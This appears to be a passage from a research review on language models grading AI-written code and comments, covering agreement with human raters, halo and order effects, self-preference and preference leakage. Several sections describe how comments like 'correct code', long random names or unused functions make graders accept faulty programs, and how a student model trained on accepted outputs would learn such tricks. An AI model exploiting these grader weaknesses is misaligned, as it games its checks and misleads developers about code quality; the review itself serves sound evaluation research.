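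A grader that agrees with people about readability in general may not agree with them about comments. In *ProjDevBench*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to review whole software projects, mostly in C++, written by AI coding agents. Several people reviewed the same projects using the same criteria. The model's readability scores correlated strongly with the average human scores, but each score covered names, structure and comments together. The model could therefore have matched people closely even if the comments had little effect on its scores.

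The same model judged whether each project followed explicit rules, such as a ban on keeping the program's main data permanently in memory. It agreed with the majority of the human reviewers 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. Rubric questions about comments can be just as specific, such as whether a docstring names every parameter or describes what happens when the list is empty.

### Too strict in English, too lenient elsewhere

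Katzy and colleagues took the specific approach much further. Five small coding models wrote 12,500 comments for real code in English, Dutch, Greek, Polish and Chinese. Experts labelled each comment as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and recorded 26 types of error, such as missing details, wrong grammar and invented content. Eight newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, then did the same labelling with access to the surrounding code and the original comment.

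The best combinations of model and prompt reached a weighted kappa of 0.6 to 0.8 on the three-way label in some languages. None reached 0.3 in Chinese, and agreement in English was lower than the researchers expected.

In English, the judges were too strict. They usually labelled a comment incorrect when the experts had called it partially correct. The experts nearly always agreed when a judge called a comment correct, but they often considered the comments labelled incorrect at least partly acceptable. A developer who keeps only the comments such a judge labels correct will lose some acceptable ones but keep few bad ones.

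A judge's approval is less reliable in the other languages, where more of the comments that judges accepted were wrong. The models that write the comments also do worse in those languages. One was correct 81% of the time in English and only 11% in Chinese, and a lenient judge would make that gap look smaller.

The judges also reported most types of error more often than the experts did, especially comments that lacked detail, left out the name of something in the code, or ended too early. They found most of the real cases of these three errors, but most of their reports were false alarms. They rarely reported that a comment ran on too long, although they were usually right when they did. A student trained on such grades would probably learn to write longer comments than people want.

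The judges did best on errors visible on the surface, such as program code, web addresses or personal information inside a comment. They did badly on grammar and other language errors. When Katzy and colleagues split the 26 types of error among seven shorter prompts, the judges found more of the real errors, but mainly because they reported about twice as many errors overall.

Some judges also failed to produce usable answers, and these failures were hard to predict. One large Qwen model returned empty results for more than 80% of the Dutch prompts when the researchers asked it to reason step by step, but the problem disappeared with a different prompt. Developers who extend a working grader to another language therefore need to check that it still returns answers and that those answers are right.

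### Comments that are fluent but false

A false comment can be worse than none, because a programmer who trusts it may use the function wrongly. Yet there is less evidence about how well graders judge the truth of comments than about how well they judge any other quality. A review of LLM judges in software engineering by He and colleagues noted that researchers had done little work on the quality of comments in general, and the three criteria in the study by Crupi and colleagues don't include truth.

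The closest evidence comes from Katzy and colleagues, whose list of errors included content that the comment-writing model had invented. Although the judges could read the code, they agreed only weakly with the experts about which comments contained such content. Language models can notice a conflict between words and code when it is extreme, as with the vegetable names, but a model's false comments are usually much more plausible.

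Checking whether a comment is true can be as hard as checking the code. The docstring "Return the median of a list of numbers" correctly describes the corrected function but not the student's original, so a grader has to find the bug to know that the original's docstring is false. A grader that misses the bug will probably accept both the function and the docstring. The false acceptance rates for functionality are therefore a rough guide to how often graders will miss false comments of this sort.

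So tests can also catch some false comments, including the student's docstring. If a docstring claims that the function ignores missing values or leaves the original list unchanged, developers can write a test for that claim or ask a model to write one. Tests can't check a comment that explains why the programmer chose a method, so a person or a grader has to judge it.

Researchers could measure the problem more directly by changing one fact in a true comment, for example from "ascending" to "descending", and checking whether graders detect the error. As with bugs inserted into code, the results might overstate how well graders detect the mistakes that models make on their own.

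### What developers choose

Ratings on a fixed set of criteria may not match what developers want in practice. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* used records of real choices that developers made between code from two language models after asking for help. The researchers collected about 500 choices in each of three settings: completions that continue the code in a file, edits that follow a written instruction, and answers in a chat. They asked 13 judges to predict the choices and showed most of the judges each pair in both orders.

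| Setting | Best judge, counting only verdicts that survived the swap | Best judge, counting all pairs | Agreement between other people and the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 68% | 61% | 83% |
| Edits | 56% | 47% | 67% |
| Chat | 67% | 58% | 70% |

A random guess would be right 50% of the time, so the best judges were only 6 to 18 percentage points above chance, even in the more favourable first column. No judge was best in every setting. GPT-5 reached 63% on completions, 53% on edits and 62% in chat. Models trained specifically as judges did no better overall than general-purpose ones.

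People also found these choices hard to predict. The human figures come from only 30 examples in each setting, so the 67% for edits could be off by about 17 points in either direction. A recorded choice also isn't always a careful judgement. The researchers worried that developers might accept the first completion without looking at the second, so they kept only cases where the developer picked the second.

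To find out why the judges and developers differed, the researchers drew up about ten criteria for each setting, such as clarity and error handling. They used GPT-5.1 to pick which of the two pieces of code did better on each criterion. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much weight the developers and each judge gave each criterion.

In chat, several judges gave more weight to explanations than developers did. When two answers differed only in how fully they explained their code, GPT-5's odds of choosing the fuller explanation were about 1.4 times the developers' odds. Developers tended to prefer shorter explanations and code that suited their particular problem. This is consistent with the study of comments by Katzy and colleagues, in which the judges tended to report missing detail.

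The mismatch went the other way for completions and edits, where judges generally gave clarity, including documentation and descriptive names, less weight than developers did. In one case, a developer chose the edit with more comments and less error handling, while the judge chose the other. But one judge, Skywork Critic, gave clarity more weight in edits than developers did, so the same correction won't work for every grader.

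This is only indirect evidence about comments, because the criterion combines them with other things. It also relies on GPT-5.1 to judge which code was clearer. GPT-5.1's scores were consistent, with a correlation of 0.91 between two rounds, but developers might not have agreed with them.

### Same scores, different choices

A grader can agree with a developer about every quality of a comment and still prefer a different one. Suppose the corrected median function has two possible docstrings. The short one is "Return the median of a list of numbers." The long one adds that the function sorts the values and takes the middle one, or the mean of the two middle ones. The grader and the developer both give these scores:

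| Docstring | Content adequacy | Conciseness | Total with equal weights | Total with adequacy counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| Long | 5 | 3 | 8 | 18 |

The developer and the grader agree perfectly on the separate scores. But if the developer weights the two criteria equally and the grader gives adequacy triple weight, the developer picks the short docstring and the grader picks the long one. A study that used a fixed rubric would therefore find the grader very reliable, even though a study of choices would count its pick as a mistake.

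The two kinds of study also differ in how hard their material is to grade. Crupi and colleagues included summaries from both strong and weak writers, and large differences in quality are easier to agree on. The pairs that developers chose between were often nearly the same, typically differing by five lines for completions and nine for edits.

Developers also know things that a grader isn't given, such as their team's conventions and what they plan to write next. A more detailed rubric can include some of this. How much each criterion should count also depends on the reader, since a beginner may want a longer docstring than an experienced programmer does.

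Separate scores make the weights easier to adjust. A team could record its own choices between pairs of comments and use them to estimate the weights, much as the researchers did to analyse their judges. It would need many choices, because some of the researchers' estimates were uncertain even with 500 per setting.

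## Do comments and presentation change the grade for functionality?

Suppose a student model puts the comment "Correct code" above its faulty median function. Python ignores comments, so the functionality score should stay the same. If the score rises, it partly measures the comments. A developer who sets separate cutoffs for functionality and comments would then check the comments twice and the code less strictly than intended.

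### Comments on unchanged code

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* by changing how programs looked without changing what they did. They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go) and picked one correct and one faulty human solution to each, for 2,000 programs in all. They removed all the comments, then made one change at a time. Six language models from 2024 and early 2025 reasoned about each version and judged it correct or incorrect, without tests or a reference solution.

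Four of the six changes added comments. One added only the words "correct code". Another said that a beginner had written the program and that it might contain mistakes. For a third, a language model wrote two or three comments that described the code wrongly, using words from the task. The table shows results for four of the graders on the Python programs. Each cell gives the share of correct programs the grader accepted, followed by the share of faulty programs it accepted.

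| Grader | No comments | "Correct code" | Written by a beginner | Wrong description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% / 37% | 92% / 49% | 80% / 29% | 61% / 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% / 37% | 88% / 48% | 76% / 32% | 69% / 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% / 19% | 83% / 35% | 53% / 13% | 49% / 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49% / 17% | 83% / 42% | 50% / 15% | 25% / 7% |

The words "correct code" made every grader more lenient, and the effect was largest for Llama-3.1-70B. In C++, Python, Java and JavaScript, its acceptance rate for correct programs rose by 25 to 34 percentage points, and its rejection rate for faulty programs fell by 20 to 25 points. The changes were slightly smaller for Go.

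The comment raised Llama's overall accuracy because Llama had been too strict. It becomes a problem when only some programs have it. In JavaScript, Llama accepted 48% of the faulty programs with the comment and 48.5% of the correct programs without it.

Suppose a student model writes 100 Python programs, half of them correct, and adds the comment "correct code" to half of the correct ones and half of the faulty ones. At Llama's rates, the grader would accept about 31 programs with the comment and 16 without. About a third of the accepted programs with the comment would be faulty, compared with a quarter of those without. If the student were trained on the accepted programs, two thirds of its training set would contain the comment, up from half of its original output, so its next version would probably write the comment more often.

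Wrong descriptions had the opposite effect. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct programs fell by 22 to 27 points in the same four languages. In one example from Moon and colleagues, the grader relied on the false description to reject a correct program. A false description justifies lowering the score for comments, but if it also lowers the functionality score, developers may throw away working code that only needed a new docstring.

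Comments that credited the program to an expert and guaranteed that it was correct had much less effect, never changing GPT-4o's acceptance of correct programs by more than about 4 points. This is odd, because they make the same claim as "correct code" more forcefully. Perhaps two words at the top of a program look like a label from whoever prepared the prompt, while the longer sentence looks like boasting. Student models probably don't write either very often. They are more likely to write something like "handles all edge cases", which the experiment didn't include, so the effect of ordinary comments could be smaller.

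Larger models weren't reliably harder to mislead. Wrong descriptions changed accuracy by an average of 21 points for GPT-4o, 16 for GPT-4o-mini, 19 for Llama-3.1-70B and 12 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Part of the gap between the two Llama models arises because the smaller one accepted only 12% of the correct Python programs to begin with, so its acceptance rate had little room to fall. With "correct code", the smaller Llama changed by 29 points and the larger one by 25.

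### Long names and unused functions

The other two changes were to the code itself. Moon and colleagues replaced each variable name with 24 random letters, which makes a program harder to read but doesn't affect how it runs. This usually made the graders more lenient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, accepted 31% of the faulty Python programs after the change, up from 19%.

In a follow-up with Gemini 2.0 Flash, one-letter names made the grader stricter, but random names of two or more letters made it more lenient, increasingly so as the names got longer. The researchers suggest that graders associate long names with sophisticated code. Another possibility is that graders lose track of what the code does and miss the fault, which would fit one of the researchers' examples, where the grader's reasoning went wrong only after the names changed.

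Simões and Venson found that meaningless names sharply lowered readability scores. The models and code differed, but the two results together suggest that the same change could lower a program's readability score and raise its functionality score.

Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding more did, at least for Gemini 2.0 Flash in Python. Eight unused functions made the programs almost six times as long and raised the share that Gemini accepted from 80% to 89% for correct programs and from 37% to 53% for faulty ones. This looks like a preference for longer code, although faults are also easier to miss in a long program.

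### Grading without the comments

Developers can grade functionality on a copy of the program with the comments and docstrings removed, then grade the comments on the full version. The comments then can't influence the functionality grade, though long names and unused functions still can. Removing comments also doesn't make the grader good at finding bugs, since GPT-4o accepted 37% of the faulty Python programs when they had no comments.

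Removing comments may deprive the grader of useful information. If the student had written "doesn't handle even-length lists yet" above its median function, the comment would have helped the grader find the bug.

Research on how well language models understand code suggests that removing comments usually does little harm. *Inside Out* (2025) reviews several such studies. In one, missing or incomplete comments made relatively little difference to models' ability to write tests for a program, while incorrect comments substantially reduced it. In another, most models understood long code better without comments, though Gemini models didn't. A third found that models summarised code more accurately without comments.

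One exception was working out what result a test should expect, where Java documentation comments alone could be as useful to models as the code with more context. Those comments describe what the code is supposed to do, which a grader should already know from the task description. Developers should therefore move any requirement that appears only in a comment into the task description before they remove the comments.

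The same precaution makes sense for the people who check a grader's work. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) asked programmers whether statements about a function's result were correct. Comments generally didn't improve their accuracy. They were less accurate with vague comments than with exact ones, and more confident with vague comments than with none. If auditors see the comments while judging functionality, the comments may mislead both them and the grader in the same way.

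### Writing test cases first

Moon and colleagues also tried a remedy that leaves the comments in place. They first gave Gemini 2.0 Flash only the task description and asked it to write at least three test cases. They then gave it the program and the test cases, and it worked through what the program would return, without running it.

| Change to the Python programs | Effect on accepting correct / faulty programs, usual prompt | Effect with test cases first |
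|---|---|---|
| "Correct code" | +8 / +12 points | +8 / +7 points |
| Long random names | +5 / +12 points | +6 / +7 points |
| Wrong description | −11 / −13 points | −3 / −3 points |

Writing test cases first is a poor remedy on its own. It removed most of the effect of wrong descriptions but only part of the effect of "correct code", and it lowered the grader's average accuracy on unchanged programs from 72% to 67%.

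The grader wrote the test cases before seeing the program, so the comments couldn't have influenced them. The comments must have affected the second step, in which the grader worked out the program's output without running it. Running the program on the test cases would avoid this problem, since comments don't change a program's output. The grader could still get an expected answer wrong, but the comments wouldn't affect that.

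### When one score affects another

Comments can also affect a functionality score indirectly. A grader that has just given a docstring 9 out of 10 may rate the code's functionality more generously. Psychologists call this the halo effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes it as the influence of an overall impression on ratings of separate qualities, and cites research on the effect in humans dating back to 1920.

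Sunkavalli measured the halo effect in the 12 models that graded student essays. Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so some correlation between scores for different criteria is legitimate. After allowing for this, the remaining correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across models. That was about the same as for the group of human raters with the stronger halo effect. On two other sets of essays, no model showed a stronger effect than the more affected of the two human raters. Language models therefore don't seem to be worse than people in this respect, but their scores for different criteria still aren't independent.

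An overall score makes the problem worse because nobody controls how much each criterion counts. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), judges gave chatbot answers an overall verdict and separate verdicts on five criteria, including correctness and style. The chatbots' overall scores correlated perfectly with their scores for style. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites measurements in which GPT-4o-mini's scores for the separate criteria could explain 74% of the variation in its overall verdicts. For a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters, the figure was only 10%. These results are another reason to calculate any combined score from the separate ones.

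Newer models can still overrate code that looks good. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) used a leading 2026 model to rate the code in 54 software directories from 1 to 5. The model tended to reward clear names, tidy structure and descriptive comments and to miss faults that would appear when the code ran. For example, one program never released the memory it used and would eventually crash. The model praised its conventional names and gave it 4 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. The study did not include ratings of the same code with worse names or without comments, so it is weaker evidence about the cause of the high ratings than the experiments by Moon and colleagues.

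Wahi tried four changes to the rubric, including stricter definitions and limits on the score for code with known kinds of defect, but none improved agreement with the reference scores. Having the judge write its reasons before the score raised exact agreement from 43% to 52%. That is a difference of only five of the 54 directories, and a language model had produced the reference scores for 39 of them. The result also doesn't show whether the comments affected the judge's scores any less.

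Another possible remedy is to ask about each criterion in a separate call, so that the grader judges the code without having just scored the comments. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared separate calls with asking about the whole rubric at once, using three inexpensive 2026 models on nine sets of essays, chatbot answers and other texts.

| Separate calls compared with one call | Number of comparisons |
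|---|---|
| Accuracy within 5 points | 16 |
| Separate calls clearly more accurate | 2 |
| Separate calls clearly less accurate | 2 |
| Result unclear | 7 |

The separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, even though there were about five times as many of them. On this evidence, they aren't worth the money for accuracy alone. But the study didn't measure the halo effect or include code. Separate calls also let developers grade functionality on a version of the program without comments, and grade comments on the full version.

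### Notes in the prompt and the order of answers

Information outside the program can change a grade too. Zhao and colleagues left the pairs of answers in *CodeJudgeBench* unchanged and added notes about them to the judging prompt. Each note described the first answer more favourably, or at least drew attention to it. One called it a refined version of the second, another said it followed an expert handbook, and a third described it as long and highly detailed. The table shows the accuracy of two small judges on new programs when the correct program came first and when it came second.

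| Note about the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B: correct first / second | Average | Qwen3-4B: correct first / second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% / 44% | 53% | 68% / 75% | 71% |
| Refined version | 87% / 17% | 52% | 77% / 65% | 71% |
| Follows a handbook | 78% / 24% | 51% | 72% / 72% | 72% |
| Long and detailed | 30% / 72% | 51% | 58% / 80% | 69% |

Even without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B favoured the first answer and Qwen3-4B the second, so the direction of the bias differs within one family of models. The notes changed which answer the judges favoured but barely changed their average accuracy. A developer who tested only pairs with the correct program first would wrongly conclude that the word "refined" made Qwen2.5-Coder-3B an excellent judge. The figures for Qwen3-4B are less certain because it gave a usable verdict on only about half of these pairs.

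The judges in the study by Zhao and colleagues seem to have treated the note about length as a criticism, though it only described an answer as long. Moon and colleagues made the programs themselves longer by adding unused functions, and this made a grader more lenient. A rubric that warns against long answers therefore may not stop a grader from favouring long code.

Zhao and colleagues also tested an unspecified GPT model, but only with the correct answer first. Its accuracy at choosing between unit tests fell from 77.46% to 62.51% when a note attributed the first answer to a well-known model, AlphaCode2, and the second to an anonymous system. (In the paper's introduction, this fall is attributed to a note about formatting and trivia, but the results give 60.96% for that note.) Since the first answer was correct, the AlphaCode2 note should have raised accuracy, but it did so only for repaired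 programs, and only slightly, from 83% to 86%. The effect of a note is therefore hard to predict, and developers should leave out who wrote an answer.

The notes mattered most when the judge was unsure. Calling the first answer "refined" raised the GPT model's accuracy on hard new programs from 60% to 75%, but its accuracy on easy ones was already 97%. Some of the gain on hard programs probably came from choosing the first answer more often, which raised scores on this test.

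Grading each pair in both orders exposes this kind of bias, but discarding the inconsistent verdicts can leave few pairs. With the "refined" note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B picked the first answer 87% of the time when that answer was correct and 83% of the time when it was wrong. It must therefore have picked the first answer in both orders on at least 70% of pairs, and discarding those would have left no more than about 30%. For discarded pairs, Zhao and colleagues recommend running tests or asking a person.

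The verdicts that remain tend to be more accurate, as they were in the study of developers' choices. They can still be wrong if the judge picks a faulty program in both orders because the program's comments sound confident.

The best 2026 models are less sensitive to order, at least outside code. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often 16 judges changed their verdict when two answers swapped places. Most did so more often on the harder of two question sets, three of them at least 2.4 times as often, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so less often. Neither set consists mainly of programming questions, so developers who use these models to compare programs should still try both orders on a sample of their own pairs before relying on a single order.

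## Does a grader favour its own writing, or a student trained on it?

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Leaving the author's name out of the prompt doesn't completely hide who wrote a program, because models differ in how they name variables, lay out docstrings and explain their code. A grader may score a familiar style higher even if it can't identify the author. In a teacher-student loop, the grader mostly scores the student's programs, but if the grader also wrote the student's training examples, the student may have learned to write like it.

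### When a higher score is deserved

A grader that scores its own programs higher than another model's isn't necessarily biased, because its programs may be better. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each compare the two models' answers to the same chatbot instructions. Qwen chose its own answers 52.3% of the time, while Llama chose Qwen's 50.0% of the time. Comparing only these two figures would suggest that Qwen slightly favoured itself. But a panel of three unrelated models chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so if the panel was right, Qwen underrated its own answers.

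Chen and colleagues measure self-preference by subtracting the panel's figure from the judge's, which gives −2.2 percentage points for Qwen. They call this difference the DBG score:

$$\text{DBG} = \text{average of } \big[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is how much better the judge's own answer is, $b$ is the judge's bias towards it, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns the total into a probability of choosing that answer (a total of 0 gives 50%).

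Under this formula, the same bias changes a judge's choices less when its own answer is much better than the other. When two answers are equally good, a bias of 0.5 raises the probability that the judge chooses its own from 50% to 62%. When the judge's answer is so much better that an unbiased judge would choose it 92% of the time, the same bias raises the probability only to 95%. A small DBG score is therefore weak evidence of fairness if the judge's answers nearly always win, as they might against a much weaker student's.

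The score also depends on the panel, which consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. On 100 pairs of answers checked by people, the panel agreed with them on 74. The panel chose the stronger of two models 66% of the time, compared with 63% for people. DBG scores of two or three points are too small to interpret when a panel like this is the reference.

### Bias or poor grading?

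Guessing may explain why small models seemed by far the most biased by this measure. Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. A model that can't grade at all and simply guesses will choose its own answer about half the time. If the panel chose that model's answers only 8% of the time, its DBG score would be 42.

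Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and measured how likely the judge was to choose it anyway. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to that competitor, and measured again. They count as self-preference only the amount by which the first probability exceeds the second. The table gives average probabilities for judges from the Qwen2.5 family, on chatbot instructions and on short Python exercises with tests.

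| Judge's size (parameters) | Chat: choosing its own worse answer | Chat: excess over other models' worse answers | Code: choosing its own faulty program | Code: excess over other models' faulty programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points | – | – |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points | 50.1% | −0.4 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points | 45.0% | +6.6 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points | 25.8% | +6.9 points |
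| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points | 15.3% | +0.5 points |
| 72 billion | – | – | 25.8% | +10.3 points |

The smallest judge was guessing. On chat, the larger models made fewer mistakes in their own favour, but a larger share of those mistakes was due to self-preference. The pattern for code is less regular, partly because each figure is based on only 45 to 107 faulty programs. For all 11 judges tested on code, the control removed at least 60% of the apparent self-preference. Seven still showed statistically significant self-preference, of about 10 points at most.

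Roytburg and colleagues found that, across all the datasets, about 90% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods also appeared when the judge graded other models' answers. One of the studies they repeated was *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), which had linked self-preference to self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from others'. With the control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior news summaries than other models' inferior ones. These results come from at most 173 summaries per model and dataset, and GPT-5 was used to identify the inferior ones. They show that the apparent favouritism had another explanation, but not that the models were unable to recognise their own text.

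### Answers of equal quality

Another way to isolate the bias is to compare only answers of about the same quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score 20 other models' answers to 100 tasks, and counted two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points out of 10. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model picked the same answer both times.

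One of the 20, LongCat-Flash-Chat, chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs. When neither answer was its own, it chose a given answer both times in 43.4% of pairs. The difference of 30.7 points is its self-preference. The baseline is below 50% because a pair with inconsistent verdicts counts for neither answer.

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had no clear preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers most strongly, at −22.9 points. Two versions of the same model could differ greatly. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 22.6 points, while an older DeepSeek-V3 scored 2.4. Of the 13 models that could reliably pick the better of two clearly unequal answers, only three were close to neutral about their own.

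Yang and colleagues also intended the baseline to remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, but it probably doesn't remove them fully. A judge that favours long answers and writes them will choose its own more often than the baseline, even if it favours other long answers just as much. The effect on a developer is similar to that of self-preference, but the remedy is different because a rubric can address length more easily than authorship. Only three of the 100 tasks involved writing code, so the figures for particular models may not apply to grading programs.

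The team reduced self-preference in four strongly biased models by an average of 31.5%. They had each model judge which answer was better on each of five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, and chose the answer that won on most of them. Much of the improvement came from LongCat, whose self-preference fell by 70%. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first didn't reliably help and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

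### Code by models and code by people

With code, tests can provide the independent judgement of quality. Crupi and colleagues used them to calculate a bias coefficient for each grader and each source of programs, which is the average grade (0 or 1) minus the average test result:

$$\text{bias coefficient} = \frac{\text{programs accepted} - \text{programs that pass the tests}}{\text{programs graded}}$$

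If a grader accepts 41 of a student's 100 programs and only 30 pass the tests, the coefficient is 0.11. As with pass rates, mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. The table shows the five best graders in the study, for Java. The middle column is a simple average over the other seven models that wrote code.

| Grader | Its own code | Other models' code | Human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | +0.41 | +0.26 | −0.47 |
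| GPT-3.5-turbo | +0.13 | +0.08 | −0.72 |
| CodeLlama 34B | +0.37 | +0.45 | −0.27 |
| CodeLlama 13B | +0.26 | +0.34 | −0.42 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | +0.24 | +0.31 | −0.36 |

Three of the five models overrated their own code less than other models' code. Crupi and colleagues found signs of self-preference only in GPT-4-turbo. They described it as minimal because the difference, though statistically significant, had a negligible effect size. Their comparison used the grades without subtracting the test results. The 0.15 gap between GPT-4-turbo's coefficients looks more substantial.

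GPT-4-turbo also overrated code by GPT-3.5-turbo (+0.35) more than code by any model outside its family. It could prefer familiar code, or related models could misunderstand the same tasks. If GPT-4-turbo misreads a task description when it writes a function, it may well misread it again when grading, and then it will accept its own mistake without any preference for its own style. Either cause would have the same effect on a training set.

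All the graders, including the three weakest, underrated human code by a large margin. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers kept only problems whose human solution passed the tests. Every human function was therefore correct, so the coefficient could only be zero or negative. GPT-4-turbo's −0.47 means that it rejected 47% of the human functions, compared with 28% of all the correct Java functions in the study, so it was still harder on human code.

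Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a language model than model-written code does. Difficulty could be another reason, because the human functions covered every problem, while the models' correct functions came only from problems they could solve, which were probably easier to grade too. In either case, a developer who mixes human code with a student's programs and filters both with such a grader will lose many good human examples.

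For summaries of code, the evidence of self-preference is weaker. GPT-4-turbo overrated the content of its own Java summaries much less than it overrated CodeLlama 7B's. But people had given its summaries nearly full marks, so it couldn't have overrated them by more than 0.32 points. Although GPT-4-turbo underrated human code, it didn't underrate human comments, and it rated their fluency higher than people did.

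Results for newer models are mixed. *CodeAlignBench* (2025) measures how well models follow developers' instructions about code, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The researchers regraded the Java and JavaScript results with GPT-5 to check for self-preference. The table shows how far each judge scored Claude's code above Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

| Test | Lead according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Lead according to GPT-5 |
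|---|---|---|
| JavaScript, follow-up instructions | 1.7 points | 2.1 points |
| JavaScript, predefined instructions | 8.6 points | 1.3 points |
| Java, follow-up instructions | 0 points | 1.7 points |
| Java, predefined instructions | −1.7 points | 1.7 points |

In just one of the four tests, Claude gave its own code a larger lead than GPT-5 gave it. There was no independent check on which judge was right, but a consistent self-preference would have appeared in more than one test.

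### Preference leakage

If a stronger model writes training examples for a student model and then grades that student, it may overrate the student for having learned its habits. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, named this problem and distinguished three ways in which the model that writes the examples can be related to the grader. The two can be the same model, one can be descended from the other (through further training or training on its outputs), or they can belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

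The main experiment used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as teachers. Each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. They started from versions of the students not yet trained to follow instructions, to avoid habits learned from other models. The teachers then judged which students gave better answers to two sets of chatbot questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

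Here are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for two copies of Mistral-7B, one taught by GPT-4o and one by Gemini:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge preferred its own student. To put a number on this, Li and colleagues compare each student's win rate from its own teacher with its average from both judges:

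$$\text{leakage score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{AA} - \bar{W}_A}{\bar{W}_A} + \frac{W_{BB} - \bar{W}_B}{\bar{W}_B}\right)$$

$W_{AA}$ is the win rate that judge A gives its own student, $\bar{W}_A$ is that student's average win rate from judges A and B, and the other two terms are the same for judge B. GPT-4o's student averaged 45.95% and Gemini's 54.05%, so the score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{55.1 - 45.95}{45.95} + \frac{63.2 - 54.05}{54.05}\right) = 18.4\%$$

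The results for the other pairs of teachers, and for a larger student, were as follows:

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B: Arena-Hard / AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-14B: Arena-Hard / AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% / 18.4% | 37.1% / 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% / 19.8% | 25.4% / 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% / 1.4% | 1.0% / 2.3% |

The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't prove that these judges were fair. The leakage score measures how much two judges disagree in favour of their own students. GPT-4o and Llama could share a bias towards the same kind of answer that makes each overrate both students equally, and the score would then be zero. People also compared the students' answers to 100 of the questions. Measured against their judgements, Gemini was the most biased towards its own student and Llama the least.

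Leakage became weaker as the teacher and the grader became less closely related. These are averages over the two question sets, with Mistral-7B as the student and GPT-4o and Gemini as the original pair:

| Relationship between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's outputs, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's outputs, different prompts | 22.3% |
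| Same family, same series (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, for example) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example) | 2.8% |

The second and third rows show that a grader's habits can pass through an intermediate model almost undiminished. A developer might therefore be using a biased grader without knowing it, since few companies disclose which models wrote their training data. Leakage also rose steadily with the share of the student's training data that came from the teacher, and it appeared even at 10%, the lowest share tested.

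The stronger model's role in the loop matters even more. In one variant, the teachers chose the better of two answers but wrote none themselves, and the researchers trained the student to make the chosen answer more likely than the other, a method called direct preference optimisation. The leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. A loop in which the stronger model only grades should therefore have less of this problem than one in which it also writes examples. Li and colleagues didn't test a loop in which a student is fine-tuned on its own high-scoring outputs.

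### What small students learn from a teacher

Among students of different sizes within the same families, the smallest, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, had the highest leakage scores. The proposed reason is that a small student can't learn everything in its teacher's answers, so it mainly learns recurring surface features, such as formatting.

Suppose a teacher always puts "Args" and "Returns" headings in its docstrings. Those headings appear in nearly every training example, while a median function that handles even-length lists may appear only a few times. A small student could learn the headings but still write a median function that returns 3 instead of 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. If the grader associates the headings with good code, it will give the function a higher score despite the bug.

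The researchers present this explanation as an assumption, and their other experiments support only part of it. A small text classifier could tell which of three teachers had trained the student behind an answer 82% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, so the students had picked up recognisable habits. The teachers did no better than chance when asked whether an answer came from their own student, so the bias doesn't seem to require deliberate recognition.

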